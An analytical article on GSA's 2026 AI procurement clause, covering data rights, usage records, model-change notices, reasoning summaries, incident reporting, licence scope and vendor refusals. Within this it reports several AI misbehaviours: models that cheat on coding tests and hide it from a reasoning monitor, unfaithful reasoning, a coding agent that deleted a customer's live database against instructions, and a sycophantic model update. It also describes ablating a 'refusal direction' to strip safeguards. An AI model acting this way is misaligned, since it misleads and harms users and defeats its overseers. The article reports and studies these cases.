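Suppose a caseworker asks whether a student loan counts as income. The platform retrieves two of the firm's notes, and the model's answer paraphrases one and quotes a sentence from the other.

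Under the June draft, the government owned the LLM's whole answer, including any Background Data quoted in it. GSA defined Data Outputs to include everything the LLM generated under the contract, "regardless of whether such output incorporates or is derived from Background Data". The same draft introduced the term Background Data, and Crowell & Moring counted the express protection for such data among the draft's key benefits for contractors. But that protection seemed to end once the data appeared in an answer.

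The Coalition called this a "circular dynamic", in which the contractor's property goes into the model, comes out as part of an answer, and becomes government property "without compensation or negotiation". Federal contracts usually protect a contractor's rights in data it develops at its own expense, and the Coalition cited the standard FAR clause on data rights and its Pentagon counterpart. It feared the June rule could also cover a contractor's prompt-writing techniques and retrieval designs.

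GSA could have replied that the firm would still own its notes. PSC read the June draft that way and welcomed "preserved contractor IP ownership", but asked GSA to narrow the ownership provisions. The automatic transfer also covered only rights the contractor "obtains" in Government Data, and the firm held the copyright in its notes before the caseworker asked anything. A court might well have decided that the quoted sentence still belonged to the firm.

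But the ownership rule had no such limit. An official could have asked the model to print the library's notes in full, one per prompt. After 600 prompts, the agency would have had a copy of the library made up entirely of Data Outputs, and could have argued that it was free to give that copy to the firm's competitor. Few agencies would try this, but a company whose main asset is its reference library has good reason not to rely on their restraint.

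The Coalition also found a gap in the June definition of Background Data, which covered only "pre-existing" content. If the firm's lawyers wrote note 601 for all customers a year into the contract, it would not clearly count as Background Data. The definition of Data Inputs, however, excluded material the contractor had "developed independently", so the two definitions didn't match. It was also unclear whether a note kept its protection when the platform copied it into a prompt.

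GSA accepted much of this in October. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, Background Data now includes content that "existed prior to, or was developed independently of" the contract, which covers note 601. Data Outputs no longer include "underlying Background Data and third-party proprietary data". The government owns the new text in the answer about student loans, but the firm keeps its rights in the quoted sentence, and would keep its rights in all 600 notes even if they were printed out.

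The exclusion for third-party data matters if the firm has licensed some of its reference material from a legal publisher. The June definition of Background Data covered only content that the contractor "owned or controlled". A firm that only has permission to display a publisher's text may neither own nor control that text.

The Coalition had wanted contractors to keep their rights in any part of an answer that "constitutes or is derived from" Background Data, which would include the paraphrase. GSA's word "underlying" suggests that it protected only the source material. That limit is reasonable, because almost everything in the answer is derived from the firm's notes in some sense, and the Coalition's version would have left the agency unsure whether it owned any of the answer. Copyright law also doesn't protect facts, so the firm has no claim to the fact that a student loan does or doesn't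 count as income.

### Custom work and feedback

The software firm might also train a version of the model on the agency's past decisions, or write instructions for its caseworkers. These are Custom Developments. Both drafts required the contractor to dedicate them to the government's "exclusive use" and barred it from reusing them for other customers without written permission.

The strict rule makes most sense for the trained model, which may have memorised details from case files, and less sense for the instructions. The Coalition warned that the rule could cover prompt libraries, workflow templates and other methods that contractors improve from one job to the next. A consulting firm that learned a better way to structure a prompt while working for one agency might not be allowed to use it for another.

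The Coalition proposed letting the government use, change and share custom work freely while the contractor kept the right to use it. It also wanted government ownership to cover only items listed as deliverables in the contract. GSA could have adopted the first proposal for instructions and templates that contain no Government Data, while keeping exclusive rights in trained models. But Wiley does not list Custom Development among the terms that GSA notably redefined in October, so the objection probably still stands.

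The March and June drafts gave the government ownership of all feedback it provided on the LLM, including feedback generated "through automated processes". The Coalition said that a contractor that learned of a defect from such feedback could not use the information to fix its commercial product, even if the fix contained no Government Data.

That reading is stricter than the text, since GSA banned using feedback for improvements only if it contained "Government Data and Government confidential information". The ban would not cover a report that said only that the platform had crashed. However, an error report often includes the prompt that caused the error, and the separate ban on improving AI models with Government Data might cover that prompt. The Coalition asked GSA to delete the feedback paragraph, or at least to let contractors use feedback after combining it and removing identifying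 details, unless the customer opted out.

### What usage records reveal

Every LLM system records how people use it. A typical entry might show the time of a request, the account that made it, the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and how long the answer took. Vendors need these records to bill customers, find faults and detect attacks.

GSA's first two drafts were unclear about who owned metadata and logs. Data Outputs included both, but excluded technical data, such as token counts and processing times, if it contained no government information or "government usage context". GSA did not define "government usage context", so a vendor could not be sure when a token count belonged to the government. The Coalition wanted contractors to keep telemetry (automatic reports on how a system is running), security logs, usage metrics and platform metadata that contained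 no government data.

Jessica Tillipman was concerned about what such records can tell a vendor. At the July session, as Will reported, she proposed three questions for deciding what the government should protect. GSA's October definition of "government usage context", as Wiley summarises it, follows them closely:

| Tillipman's question | October definition |
|---|---|
| Is the information tied to government use? | The record exists because the government used the LLM under the contract |
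| Does it reveal how the government operates? | It reveals how the government works, or reasonably supports a material inference about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods |
| Can someone draw that conclusion even if no single record reveals it? | The test applies to one record or to several "in the aggregate" |

The third question matters most to vendors, because removing names from records does not solve the problem it raises. In January 2018, analysts found the outlines of military bases on a public map made by the fitness app Strava. The company had combined its users' exercise routes and removed their names, and no single run revealed a base. The Coalition's proposal for combined, de-identified feedback carries a similar risk.

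One record from the benefits agency shows that an answer took 1.8 seconds, which reveals almost nothing about the agency. Another shows that an investigator's account sent 40 questions about one chain of care homes in a day. This suggests an investigation even if the vendor never reads the full text of the questions, so the record meets the October test. A third record is a year of hourly token counts from the agency's fraud unit. Each count is harmless alone, but together they might show a surge before every round of prosecutions, and a vendor could use that pattern to guess when the next round was coming.

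GSA's test is somewhat more precise than Tillipman's. An inference must be "material" and concern something nonpublic, which excludes trivial guesses and conclusions that anyone could draw from the agency's website. Those limits do not clearly apply to records that directly reveal "how the Government works", a phrase that could cover even office hours.

Tillipman was "obviously thrilled" with the added clarity but told Will there was "still a lot of work to do". GSA also met part of the Coalition's request by excluding "technical system-level generated information" from Data Outputs. The new definition presumably limits this exclusion, as the undefined phrase did in earlier drafts. If so, contractors can keep routine technical records, but not the broad category of usage metrics the Coalition wanted.

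The hardest cases will involve records that become revealing as they accumulate. The software firm may safely treat one day's token counts as its own, then find a year later that the full series is Government Data, which it may not use for business planning and must eventually delete. The firm usually won't know enough about the agency's work to tell when this happens. The agency could avoid the problem by listing in each order which records the firm may keep, in how much detail and for how long.

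## Notices of model changes, records of reasoning and incident reports

An agency sees little of what happens inside an LLM system it buys, so GSA also wrote reporting duties into the clause. Contractors must tell the agency when a model changes, provide a record of the steps between a prompt and an answer, and report security incidents and violations of the clause.

| Duty | March draft | June draft | October clause |
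|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a planned material change | 30 days before | 30 days before | Unconfirmed |
| Trial access to a successor model | 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones | Same | Same, with a separate rule when another company retires the model |
| Notice of a change that makes the model worse | Within 7 days of identifying it | Same | Within 7 days, for a "material change" |
| Summary of intermediate steps | Part of the product, no deadline | Same | Same |
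| Report of a security incident | Within 72 hours of discovery | Same | Probably the same |
| Report of a violation of the clause | None | Within 72 hours, for any known violation | Within 72 hours, for a material violation |

Will and Zava describe the October clause's change notices without mentioning the 30-day rule, so it is unclear whether GSA kept it. They don't mention reporting security incidents either, but GSA had little reason to drop that duty, since many federal contractors already have it under other rules.

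### A hosted model that changes without warning

Suppose the case-management platform uses a model hosted by the model company. The company installs a new version under the same name and tells nobody, because its own tests show an improvement. The new version writes shorter summaries and often leaves out the reasons claimants gave for missing appointments. A caseworker notices two weeks later and complains to the software firm, which spends three days comparing summaries before it can confirm the change.

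The June draft required the firm to give the agency written notice 30 days before any "planned material change", which included replacing or materially changing an LLM. Only the model company had planned this change, and the provision did not specify whose plan counted. The software firm didn't know about the change, so it could not give notice either way.

The seven-day duty is easier to meet because it starts when the contractor identifies the change. In the example, the firm has until 24 days after the summaries got worse to report the change. A firm that never tests its model may not identify any changes, and so may have none to report. In the March and June drafts, GSA partly dealt with this by requiring contractors to check the system's outputs regularly against verified facts. But contractors could not use the agency's own answers in these checks, so the software firm would have had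 to invent case files, and would have caught the fault only if some of those files included missed appointments.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. It had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Under a 30-day notice rule, customers would have been told about the update but not about the flattery.

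### Why Palantir called the notices "unworkable"

At the July session, Palantir's Menaka Kalaskar called the seven-day and 30-day notices "unworkable" for companies that sell software as a service, FedScoop reported. These companies run the software on their own servers and update it for all customers at once. BSA said that having to notify each contracting officer in writing would in effect force the companies to maintain a separate government version. It also warned that a 30-day wait could delay emergency security patches and leave government systems exposed.

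The warning about patches was overstated. The 30-day rule covered planned changes, and another paragraph covered emergency changes. According to the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT, 2026), a badly placed "or" in the emergency paragraph might have required contractors to report every unannounced change, however trivial.

GSA's definition of a material change was a bigger problem because it covered "any modification that could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract, and almost any software change could do that. ACT pointed to an Amazon outage that began when someone mistyped a command during routine work. It estimated that contractors might have to list hundreds or thousands of changes a day, including automatic ones that add computing power when demand rises. A contracting officer who didn't know how the system worked would learn little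 from such a list.

ACT wanted the definition to cover changes "likely to affect" the contract, judged by the degree of risk and the importance of the system. BSA wanted to limit it to changes that harm security, data handling or functions the customer relies on. Either version would have removed most of the pointless notices. BSA also wanted ordinary release notes to count as notice, which would save contractors work but leave each agency to search its suppliers' release notes for changes that affect it.

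Palantir's objection is weaker when the change is a new model. Model companies often offer dated versions that are meant to stay the same until they are retired. Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire a year-old version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, as Zava noted. With 61 days' warning, a software firm could spend a month choosing a replacement and still give an agency 30 days' notice. In the earlier example, the firm could have avoided the surprise by using a dated version, if the model company offered one. The firm would have less control over the filters and other software that the model company runs around the model.

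The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement proposed a narrower fix, under which contractors would make reasonable efforts to give both kinds of notice, and only about changes they knew of or could reasonably discover from the developer's disclosures. This seems right for a firm that doesn't control the model. The agency would still get no warning of an update the developer didn't disclose, but a stricter rule for the software firm wouldn't produce that warning either.

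### The October wording of the seven-day notice

The June clause required contractors to report "any change that materially increases output bias", weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. Read literally, "materially" applied only to bias, so even a slight loss of performance had to be reported. According to Will, the October clause instead refers to a "material change that materially increases" bias or has one of the other effects. The change itself must therefore be material in every case.

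How much this narrows the duty depends on what "material change" means. If GSA kept the June definition, adding "material" excludes almost nothing, because any change that weakens a model's guardrails could also affect its trustworthiness. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* does not list the term among the notable new definitions. If "material" has its ordinary meaning, the software firm would not have to report small drops in quality. It would have to report the missing explanations under either reading, since they could affect a claimant's benefits.

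### Trying the replacement first

In all three versions, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use a successor model alongside the old one before the old one is withdrawn. The March version of this duty already had the same periods and "reasonable effort" standard as the June version, although the law firm PilieroMazza (2026) described the June version as far less burdensome.

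During the trial, the benefits agency could have run a hundred old case files through both models, compared the summaries, and probably spotted the missing explanations in an afternoon. But the length of the trial depends on whether the new version is "major" or "minor". GSA did not define those terms in March, and a model company can number its versions however it likes.

When another company controls the retirement, a separate rule in the October clause requires the contractor to pass on that company's notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. If this rule had applied to the Claude retirement, the software firm would have had to tell the agency by October 7, leaving almost eight weeks for testing if the replacement was ready. The rule doesn't help with a silent update, because the model company sends no notice and the old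 version is already gone.

### The steps between a prompt and an answer

GSA's March draft required a summary of intermediate steps from any system that reasons before answering, retrieves documents or acts as an agent. The summary had to cover at least the system's main actions and decision points, which model handled the request and why, and how the system found its information. It also had to include links to the sources and relevant excerpts.

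When a caseworker asks whether a student loan counts as income, the record might show that the platform searched the firm's 600 notes, retrieved two of them and sent the question to the larger of two models. The caseworker could then open the two notes and find that one was out of date. This part of the record is useful even if nobody understands how the model works internally.

The Coalition's complaint that contractors cannot make a model company disclose these steps applies to only part of the record. The software firm runs the search and chooses the model, so it can log both. Only the model company can record the reasoning the model generates before answering, and the company may not want to share it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the full reasoning from customers and showed a summary, partly for competitive reasons. However, a firm that runs an open-weight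 model on its own servers can usually save everything the model generates.

GSA largely accepted this limit in October. According to Zava, the summary must cover recorded actions, the choice of model, the sources retrieved and any access by human reviewers, but only to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. The agency must be able to get the summary through a documented software interface. If the product lacks a required function when the agency awards the contract, the contractor can use best efforts to build it and provide an alternative in the meantime.

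The limit is fair to the software firm, but the firm will have little to disclose if its system keeps few records. An agency that expects to investigate wrong answers should state in its order which steps the system must record.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

The participants in the July session who asked for the full reasoning warned that summaries might give officials a false sense of security, according to Alston & Bird. GSA conceded part of the point in October by stating in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but it did not give officials a better record to read.

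The full text would not be a faithful explanation either. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, but the benefits agency could still have this problem. If a caseworker's prompt mentions a suspicion of fraud, the suspicion could influence the summary without appearing in the reasoning.

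Another 2025 study gives the critics more support. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks, such as making a test pass without solving the problem. The monitor caught 95% of the main kinds of cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, but 60% when it could see only the actions and results. The two studies probably differ because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, while a complicated cheat takes planning.

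The critics were right that the full reasoning is worth having, as long as officials treat it as a source of leads. A suspicious passage is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is little evidence that nothing went wrong.

Baker and colleagues also found that when they trained a model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it often went on cheating but stopped writing about it. If GSA obtained the full reasoning and used it against vendors, for example as evidence of ideological bias, developers would have a reason to train their models to leave such content out of their reasoning, which would make the record less useful to the agency.

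### Security incidents and violations

In March, GSA gave contractors 72 hours to report any "confirmed or suspected" security incident to the contracting officer and to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They had to send daily updates until they had resolved the incident, and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. The June wording that the Coalition quoted refers to "any incident", but also covers incidents at other companies that handle the agency's data.

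The Coalition complained that contractors already report incidents under Pentagon rules, FedRAMP and CISA directives, so one event could require several reports to different officials. GSA had dealt with some of this overlap by letting FedRAMP's procedures prevail when the rules conflict. BSA objected to reporting incidents that had not affected the agency's data, and to daily updates that take staff away from fixing the problem. It also wanted the 72 hours to start only when the contractor has confirmed an incident. That last change could delay the agency's response, because an investigation may take weeks and the agency might want to stop sending case files in the meantime.

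ACT pointed out that the duty to keep logs could conflict with the duty to delete government data when the contract ends. If an incident occurred a month before the contract ended, the software firm would have to keep the evidence for two months after the deletion was due. The drafts allowed the contracting officer to resolve this by postponing the deletion in writing.

Participants in the July session wanted reports on what a model does on its own initiative and on the systems that train successor models, where tampering could affect every later answer. GSA had taken its definition of an incident from a 2014 cybersecurity law, which covers events that endanger information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violate a law or a security or acceptable-use policy. This definition fits a hacker better than an AI agent that misuses access it legitimately has. In July 2025, for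 example, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to change anything.

If an agent in the case-management platform closed 40 benefits cases without being asked, the agency could call this a security incident, while the software firm could call it a malfunction and report nothing. The Coalition asked GSA to define AI incidents separately because contractors did not know which events to report. Both sides could therefore accept a definition that covered, for instance, any unrequested action that alters government records, though they might still disagree about how quickly to report it.

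The June version of the clause would have required contractors to report any known violation within 72 hours, even one as minor as sending the agency a list of suppliers a day late. In October, GSA limited the duty to material violations. This fixed the problem but makes each report riskier for the contractor. A firm that files one admits in writing that the breach was material, which the government would otherwise have to prove if it sued under the False Claims Act.

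## The government's right to use the AI and vendors' own terms

AI companies sell access to their models under their own terms, which usually prohibit some uses, such as developing weapons or tracking people. A company can enforce these prohibitions by suspending a customer, filtering out certain prompts, or training the model to decline prohibited requests. All three versions of GSA's clause override vendors' terms that conflict with it. In March, GSA also tried to limit refusals by AI systems.

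Suppose the benefits agency's fraud unit wants to use the case-management platform to profile a claimant's daily movements from their public social media posts, and that this is lawful. The model company's policy forbids tracking individuals, and the software firm accepted that policy when it signed up for the model.

### The March licence

GSA's March draft gave the government a royalty-free licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The licence was non-exclusive, so the vendor could still sell the system to others, but it was also irrevocable, so the vendor could not withdraw it in response to misuse. The law was the only limit on use, so the fraud unit could have its profile even if the model company's policy prohibited it.

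The licence lasted for "the duration of this contract". An order may last a year, but a Schedule contract can run for 20 years with extensions. GSA also defined "Government" as any entity authorised to buy through GSA, which includes some state and local buyers. Read literally, the clause might have licensed the platform to all of these buyers through one agency's order. GSA almost certainly did not intend this, because the other buyers would have had little need to buy their own licences.

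An agency and its contractor could agree to narrower terms for a particular order, because the licence was in one of the paragraphs that GSA let them revise. But the agency had little reason to give up rights it already held.

### Which refusals the March draft prohibited

Under GSA's clause, the AI system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a company's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, so the rule's effect depended on what caused a refusal.

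| Why the platform won't produce the profile | What the March draft required |
|---|---|
| The model company's usage policy forbids it | The clause overrides the policy |
| A filter blocks the prompt before it reaches the model | Someone must switch off or adjust the filter for the agency |
| The system prompt tells the model to decline | Someone must rewrite the system prompt |
| The model declines because of its training | Nobody has to retrain the model or change its weights |
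| A law forbids the profile | Nothing, since the refusal is not discretionary |

The law firm Gibson Dunn similarly expected the rule to affect "filters or other guardrails at the inference level", meaning those that operate while the model is answering (*GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements*, 2026).

Trained refusals are the hardest case because GSA prohibited them in one sentence and, in the next, ruled out the obvious remedy of changing the model's weights. The most sensible reading is that the software firm would not have breached the contract if the model refused because of its training. But the firm might still have had to try other remedies, such as telling the model in its system prompt that the users are authorised investigators.

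GSA's exception doesn't clearly cover another way to suppress trained refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found that 13 open chat models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed one pattern from the models' internal signals as they ran. The method requires no retraining or new weights. GSA probably did not have it in mind, but an agency could have asked for it under the March wording. The software firm could have used it only on a model it ran itself.

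GSA did not define "discretionary". A company might block a task, such as guessing from someone's posts whether they are lying about a disability, because its own tests show that the model does it badly. Such a block is a company policy, but also a judgment about accuracy, and elsewhere in the draft GSA required models to acknowledge uncertainty. A vendor could not have known which requirement mattered more.

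### The break with Anthropic

Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the March draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In a statement on February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to lift two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI, since the government can buy detailed records of people's movements without a warrant, and that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a human.

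The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate how it operated. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. GSA removed Anthropic from the Schedule and released the draft clause a week later.

The government's demand predated the break, though the timing suggests a connection. In a January 9 memo on AI strategy, Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. GSA extended a similar demand to civilian purchases and added the rule on refusals.

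OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within a day of Trump's order. It said it had agreed to allow lawful use but kept control of its safety software. The March rule on refusals would have taken away much of that control in sales through GSA.

Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the Pentagon's designation. On April 8, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another law, and it is unconfirmed whether that one still stands. GSA, at least, is doing business with the company again. In September, Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that agencies could buy Claude for $1 per user until October 31. The discount that Wilkinson reported in late October replaced that offer.

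### The Chamber of Commerce's objections

In its April comment, *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (Richards, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a national business association, supported GSA's intention to let agencies do their jobs "without unnecessary constraints from industry", and did not defend vendors' right to restrict lawful government work. The Chamber was concerned about liability because, under such a broad licence, an agency could use AI systems in ways "for which they were neither designed, tested, nor intended", and the vendor might be blamed for the results.

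This concern is reasonable. The software firm may have tested its platform on thousands of case summaries but never on social media posts. If the profile confused two people with the same name and the agency stopped the wrong person's benefits, the firm could end up in a dispute about a use it had never offered.

The Chamber also feared that officials might read the licence as granting "government purpose rights". The Pentagon usually applies this category to technology developed partly with public money, whereas companies mostly build commercial AI at their own expense. The Chamber asked GSA to tie the government's use to a system's documented capabilities and to the terms on which the vendor sells it. The first condition would address untested uses, but the second would bring back every restriction in the vendor's policy, which seems at odds with the Chamber's support for GSA's aim.

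Richards argued that the clause as a whole departed so far from commercial terms that agencies would end up buying special government products, which would cost more and might do less. One example was the March rule against proprietary technologies that "create vendor dependencies". The Chamber called this a de facto ban on modern online software, because almost all large business platforms contain proprietary parts. It also objected that exporting data in a form that another system could fully reconstruct would reveal the design of the vendor's database, which is often a trade secret. It proposed requiring at least one open way to export the data. The benefits agency could then take its case files to a new supplier, which might have to rebuild some of the links between them.

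### What changed in June and October

GSA dropped the rule on refusals from the June draft and narrowed the licence, as Pullin and colleagues noted. The table is based on their comparison, the June wording quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), and Wiley's account of the October clause.

| Term | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
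| Permitted purposes | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of work in the contract or order | No reported change |
| Duration of the licence | The whole contract | The work defined in the contract or order | No reported change |
| What the government may use | The AI system | The commercially available features and functions needed for the work | No reported change |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Prohibited | No rule | No reported rule |
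| Vendor terms that conflict with the clause | Overridden | Overridden | Overridden |

Will and Wiley's alert do not mention the licence among the October changes, so GSA probably kept the June version, though this is unconfirmed.

The June licence was still irrevocable and royalty-free, but it let the fraud unit do much less. If the agency had ordered summaries of case files, a profile built from social media would be outside the scope of work. If the order covered fraud investigations, the unit could ask for the profile, but the model company's filter might still block it. The agency had a right to the "commercially available" product, which comes with the same filter private customers get. But the licence applied "unless specified otherwise", so an agency could try to negotiate a version without the filter.

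PSC welcomed the narrower licence. Venable called it much improved but said the government's right to let its other contractors use the LLM could be a problem. An agency might, for instance, give access to a consulting firm that sells a competing platform. Vendors often forbid competitors from using their products, but the clause would override that ban if it conflicted with the licence.

GSA's June draft had no equivalent of the March provision that let the parties revise the licence for an order. Pullin and colleagues noted that any adjustment now needed the contracting officer's written authorisation.

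They also warned that refusals could still breach the neutrality rules. A model that drafts talking points for one side of a debate but refuses to for the other might violate the June duty to "ensure" neutrality, even if the vendor only left its usual safety filters on. They advised contractors to record the government requests that their models refused. The October standard of "reasonable efforts" reduces this risk, but the agency can still suspend a model that refuses too often.

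### How the clause outranks a vendor's agreement

A government contract for commercial software consists of several documents, which may contradict one another. GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026) ranks them in nine tiers, in order of precedence. The "schedule of supplies/services", which normally lists what the agency is buying, is in the first tier, and the vendor's licence agreement is in the fourth. GSA once proposed moving licence agreements to a different tier, but returned them to the fourth after two respondents commented (GSA, 2018).

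In both drafts, GSA declared that the AI clause was part of the schedule of supplies and services. The clause therefore ranked equally with the schedule's other terms, such as the number of licences ordered, and prevailed over the vendor's agreement in any conflict. Otherwise, the clause might have been an addendum in the fourth tier, alongside the agreement GSA meant it to override.

GSA's existing rules already give the government some protection from vendors' terms. An official who clicks "I agree" does not bind the government to pay a vendor's legal costs. A supplier that thinks an agency has broken the supplier's terms has to keep performing the contract while it pursues a claim. After the award, the supplier also cannot tighten its terms in a way that changes the government's rights unless both sides sign a contract modification.

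These rules generally did not remove limits on use that were in the agreement from the start, which was a gap from the government's point of view. The AI clause did remove such limits. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out that the March draft would have overridden even terms the government had previously accepted. Sheppard Mullin called this a departure from roughly a decade in which GSA had tried to match commercial software terms where the law allowed it.

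The ranking settles conflicts only between the parties to the government contract. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company is responsible for its AI supplier's compliance, but its contract with that supplier is a click-through agreement that it can't negotiate.

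The software firm would have had the same problem in March. It would have promised the agency any lawful use after promising the model company not to track individuals. Refusing to produce the profile would have broken its promise to the agency. Producing it would have broken its promise to the model company, which could then have ended the firm's access to the model. That would have shut down the summary button for all the firm's customers.

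### The Coalition's proposed limits

The June draft kept the clause in the highest tier. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that a high ranking does not help a contractor obtain anything from a model company and only makes the contractor liable for failing to obtain it. For example, the draft required the contractor to report whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws, information that model companies typically don't give their customers.

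The Coalition asked for three changes. The clause would override only those commercial terms that directly govern the security, integrity and confidentiality of Government Data. Contractors would have to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to get any information or commitments they needed from a model company, and they would have a safe harbour if the company refused to cooperate.

The second request is the easiest to justify because it still requires the software firm to ask and keep asking. The safe harbour would excuse the firm even if it could have chosen a more cooperative supplier. GSA could have limited the safe harbour to cases where no suitable supplier would accept the terms.

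The request to narrow the override goes too far. It would leave the model company's usage policy in force, as many vendors want, but it would also leave in force a standard term that lets the vendor replace a model without notice, because that term concerns the product, not data security. The clause's notice requirement would then have little effect. GSA could have avoided this by listing the kinds of commercial terms that the clause overrides.

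### The government's case for uniform terms

GSA wrote the clause while agencies were rapidly adopting LLMs, often through GSA contracts. An official who orders a chatbot for a benefits office is unlikely to compare vendors' usage policies, or to notice that one of them lets the vendor keep prompts. A standard clause gives every agency the same protection without each official having to negotiate it.

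When the Environmental Protection Agency added standard language on commercial licences to its contracts in 2021, it argued that negotiating these terms wasted both sides' time because the law had generally decided the outcome in advance. It said fixed terms would speed up awards and lower the cost of preparing bids, including for small businesses.

That reasoning works well for the terms the EPA had in mind, which the government could not lawfully accept anyway, but less well for limits on use. No law covers whether a model company must help a fraud unit track claimants, so a standard clause on that question replaces terms the two sides would otherwise negotiate.

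The Trump administration also argued, against Anthropic, that elected officials, legislators and courts should decide what the government may do, and that a software supplier should not add its own restrictions. This argument is somewhat persuasive when an agency depends on a single supplier. But a company that declines to sell a service does not stop the government from acting, and the agency can look for another supplier. The vendor may also know better than the agency where its model is unreliable.

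Uniform terms can still limit the government's rights. The June licence was the same for every vendor, and it tied those rights to the work the government had ordered.

### The October wording on precedence

GSA kept the override in October. According to Wiley's alert, the clause prevails over conflicting contractor policies, terms of service and other commercial agreements. GSA expressly included "click-wrap" terms, which a user accepts by clicking a button, and "browse-wrap" terms, which a user is treated as accepting by using a website. This should prevent arguments about whether a caseworker accepted the model company's policy by logging in.

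GSA also stated a limit on what the clause replaces, though the scope of that limit is unconfirmed. Whatever that limit is, the clause overrides only terms that conflict with it, so a vendor's terms on support hours or warranties can stay in force if the clause doesn't address them.

If the agency's order for the fraud unit includes profiles built from social media, the model company's policy conflicts with the licence. Between the agency and the software firm, the licence overrides the policy, but the model company has to allow the use only if it has accepted the clause. The firm should ask the model company about this use before it bids, while it can still choose another model or leave the profiles out of its offer.

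## Whether GSA may impose the clause

GSA can override a vendor's terms only if it has the legal power to put the clause into its contracts in the first place. In August, Palantir argued that it doesn't. The law firm Freshfields wrote to GSA on the company's behalf, and Washington Technology reported four main legal arguments:

- GSA has no authority of its own to make the rule.
- Congress must clearly authorise an agency to decide a question of "vast economic and political significance", and has not done so here.
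- The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act (FASA) forbids requirements that go beyond standard commercial practice.
- The clause conflicts with defence purchasing law on required clauses and intellectual property.

### GSA's purchasing powers

Palantir said GSA had no independent authority to issue a governmentwide rule, and 41 U.S.C. 1303 gives this argument some support. Under that statute, GSA, the Pentagon and NASA write the FAR together. An agency acting alone may issue only purchasing regulations that carry out governmentwide policy within the agency or meet its own "specific and unique needs". Every agency that uses a chatbot needs to protect its data, so that need is not unique to GSA.

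GSA can reply that buying for other agencies is its specific role. Under 40 U.S.C. 501, its administrator buys goods and services for them where this is advantageous, and sets policies for doing so. GSA pointed to these powers in the March draft by defining "Government" with reference to sections 501 and 502. The deviation memo also applies only to GSA's own purchasing.

Palantir undermined its own argument by warning that agencies would buy outside GSA. If they can easily do so, the clause is not a governmentwide rule. But the clause may come to work like one, because President Trump ordered agencies in March 2025 to move their purchases of common goods and services to GSA.

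At the July session, Palantir's Menaka Kalaskar said the clause was "not required by statute or any other rule", according to FedScoop. That is true of most of the wording, but Congress did require the government to address the clause's subject in AI contracts. In the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, it told OMB to ensure that these contracts cover the ownership and security of government data, including data that subcontractors hold. OMB's memo M-25-22 helps carry out that instruction, and *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* describes the clause as issued under the memo.

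The act doesn't support the whole clause, however. It exempts common commercial products, but GSA included document tools in the clause in October. To apply the clause to an office suite with a writing assistant, GSA would have to rely on its general purchasing powers. Palantir's argument about authority is therefore weak against the core data terms and somewhat stronger against the clause's coverage of ordinary software.

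### The major questions doctrine

Palantir's second argument relies on the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming power over a question of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress.

The closest precedent is the Biden administration's mandate that federal contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19. GSA imposed that mandate through a class deviation too, and Venable recalled that GSA threatened to stop Schedule sellers from receiving new orders until they accepted the change. Three federal appeals courts ruled against the mandate. A fourth upheld it, then vacated its decision because the administration had ended the mandate.

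The judges who ruled against the mandate doubted that Congress intended a purchasing law to govern the health of contractors' workers. The AI clause, by contrast, mostly concerns the product and the customer's data. A benefits agency that tells its supplier not to retain case files is acting as an ordinary buyer, and probably doesn't need special permission from Congress to do so.

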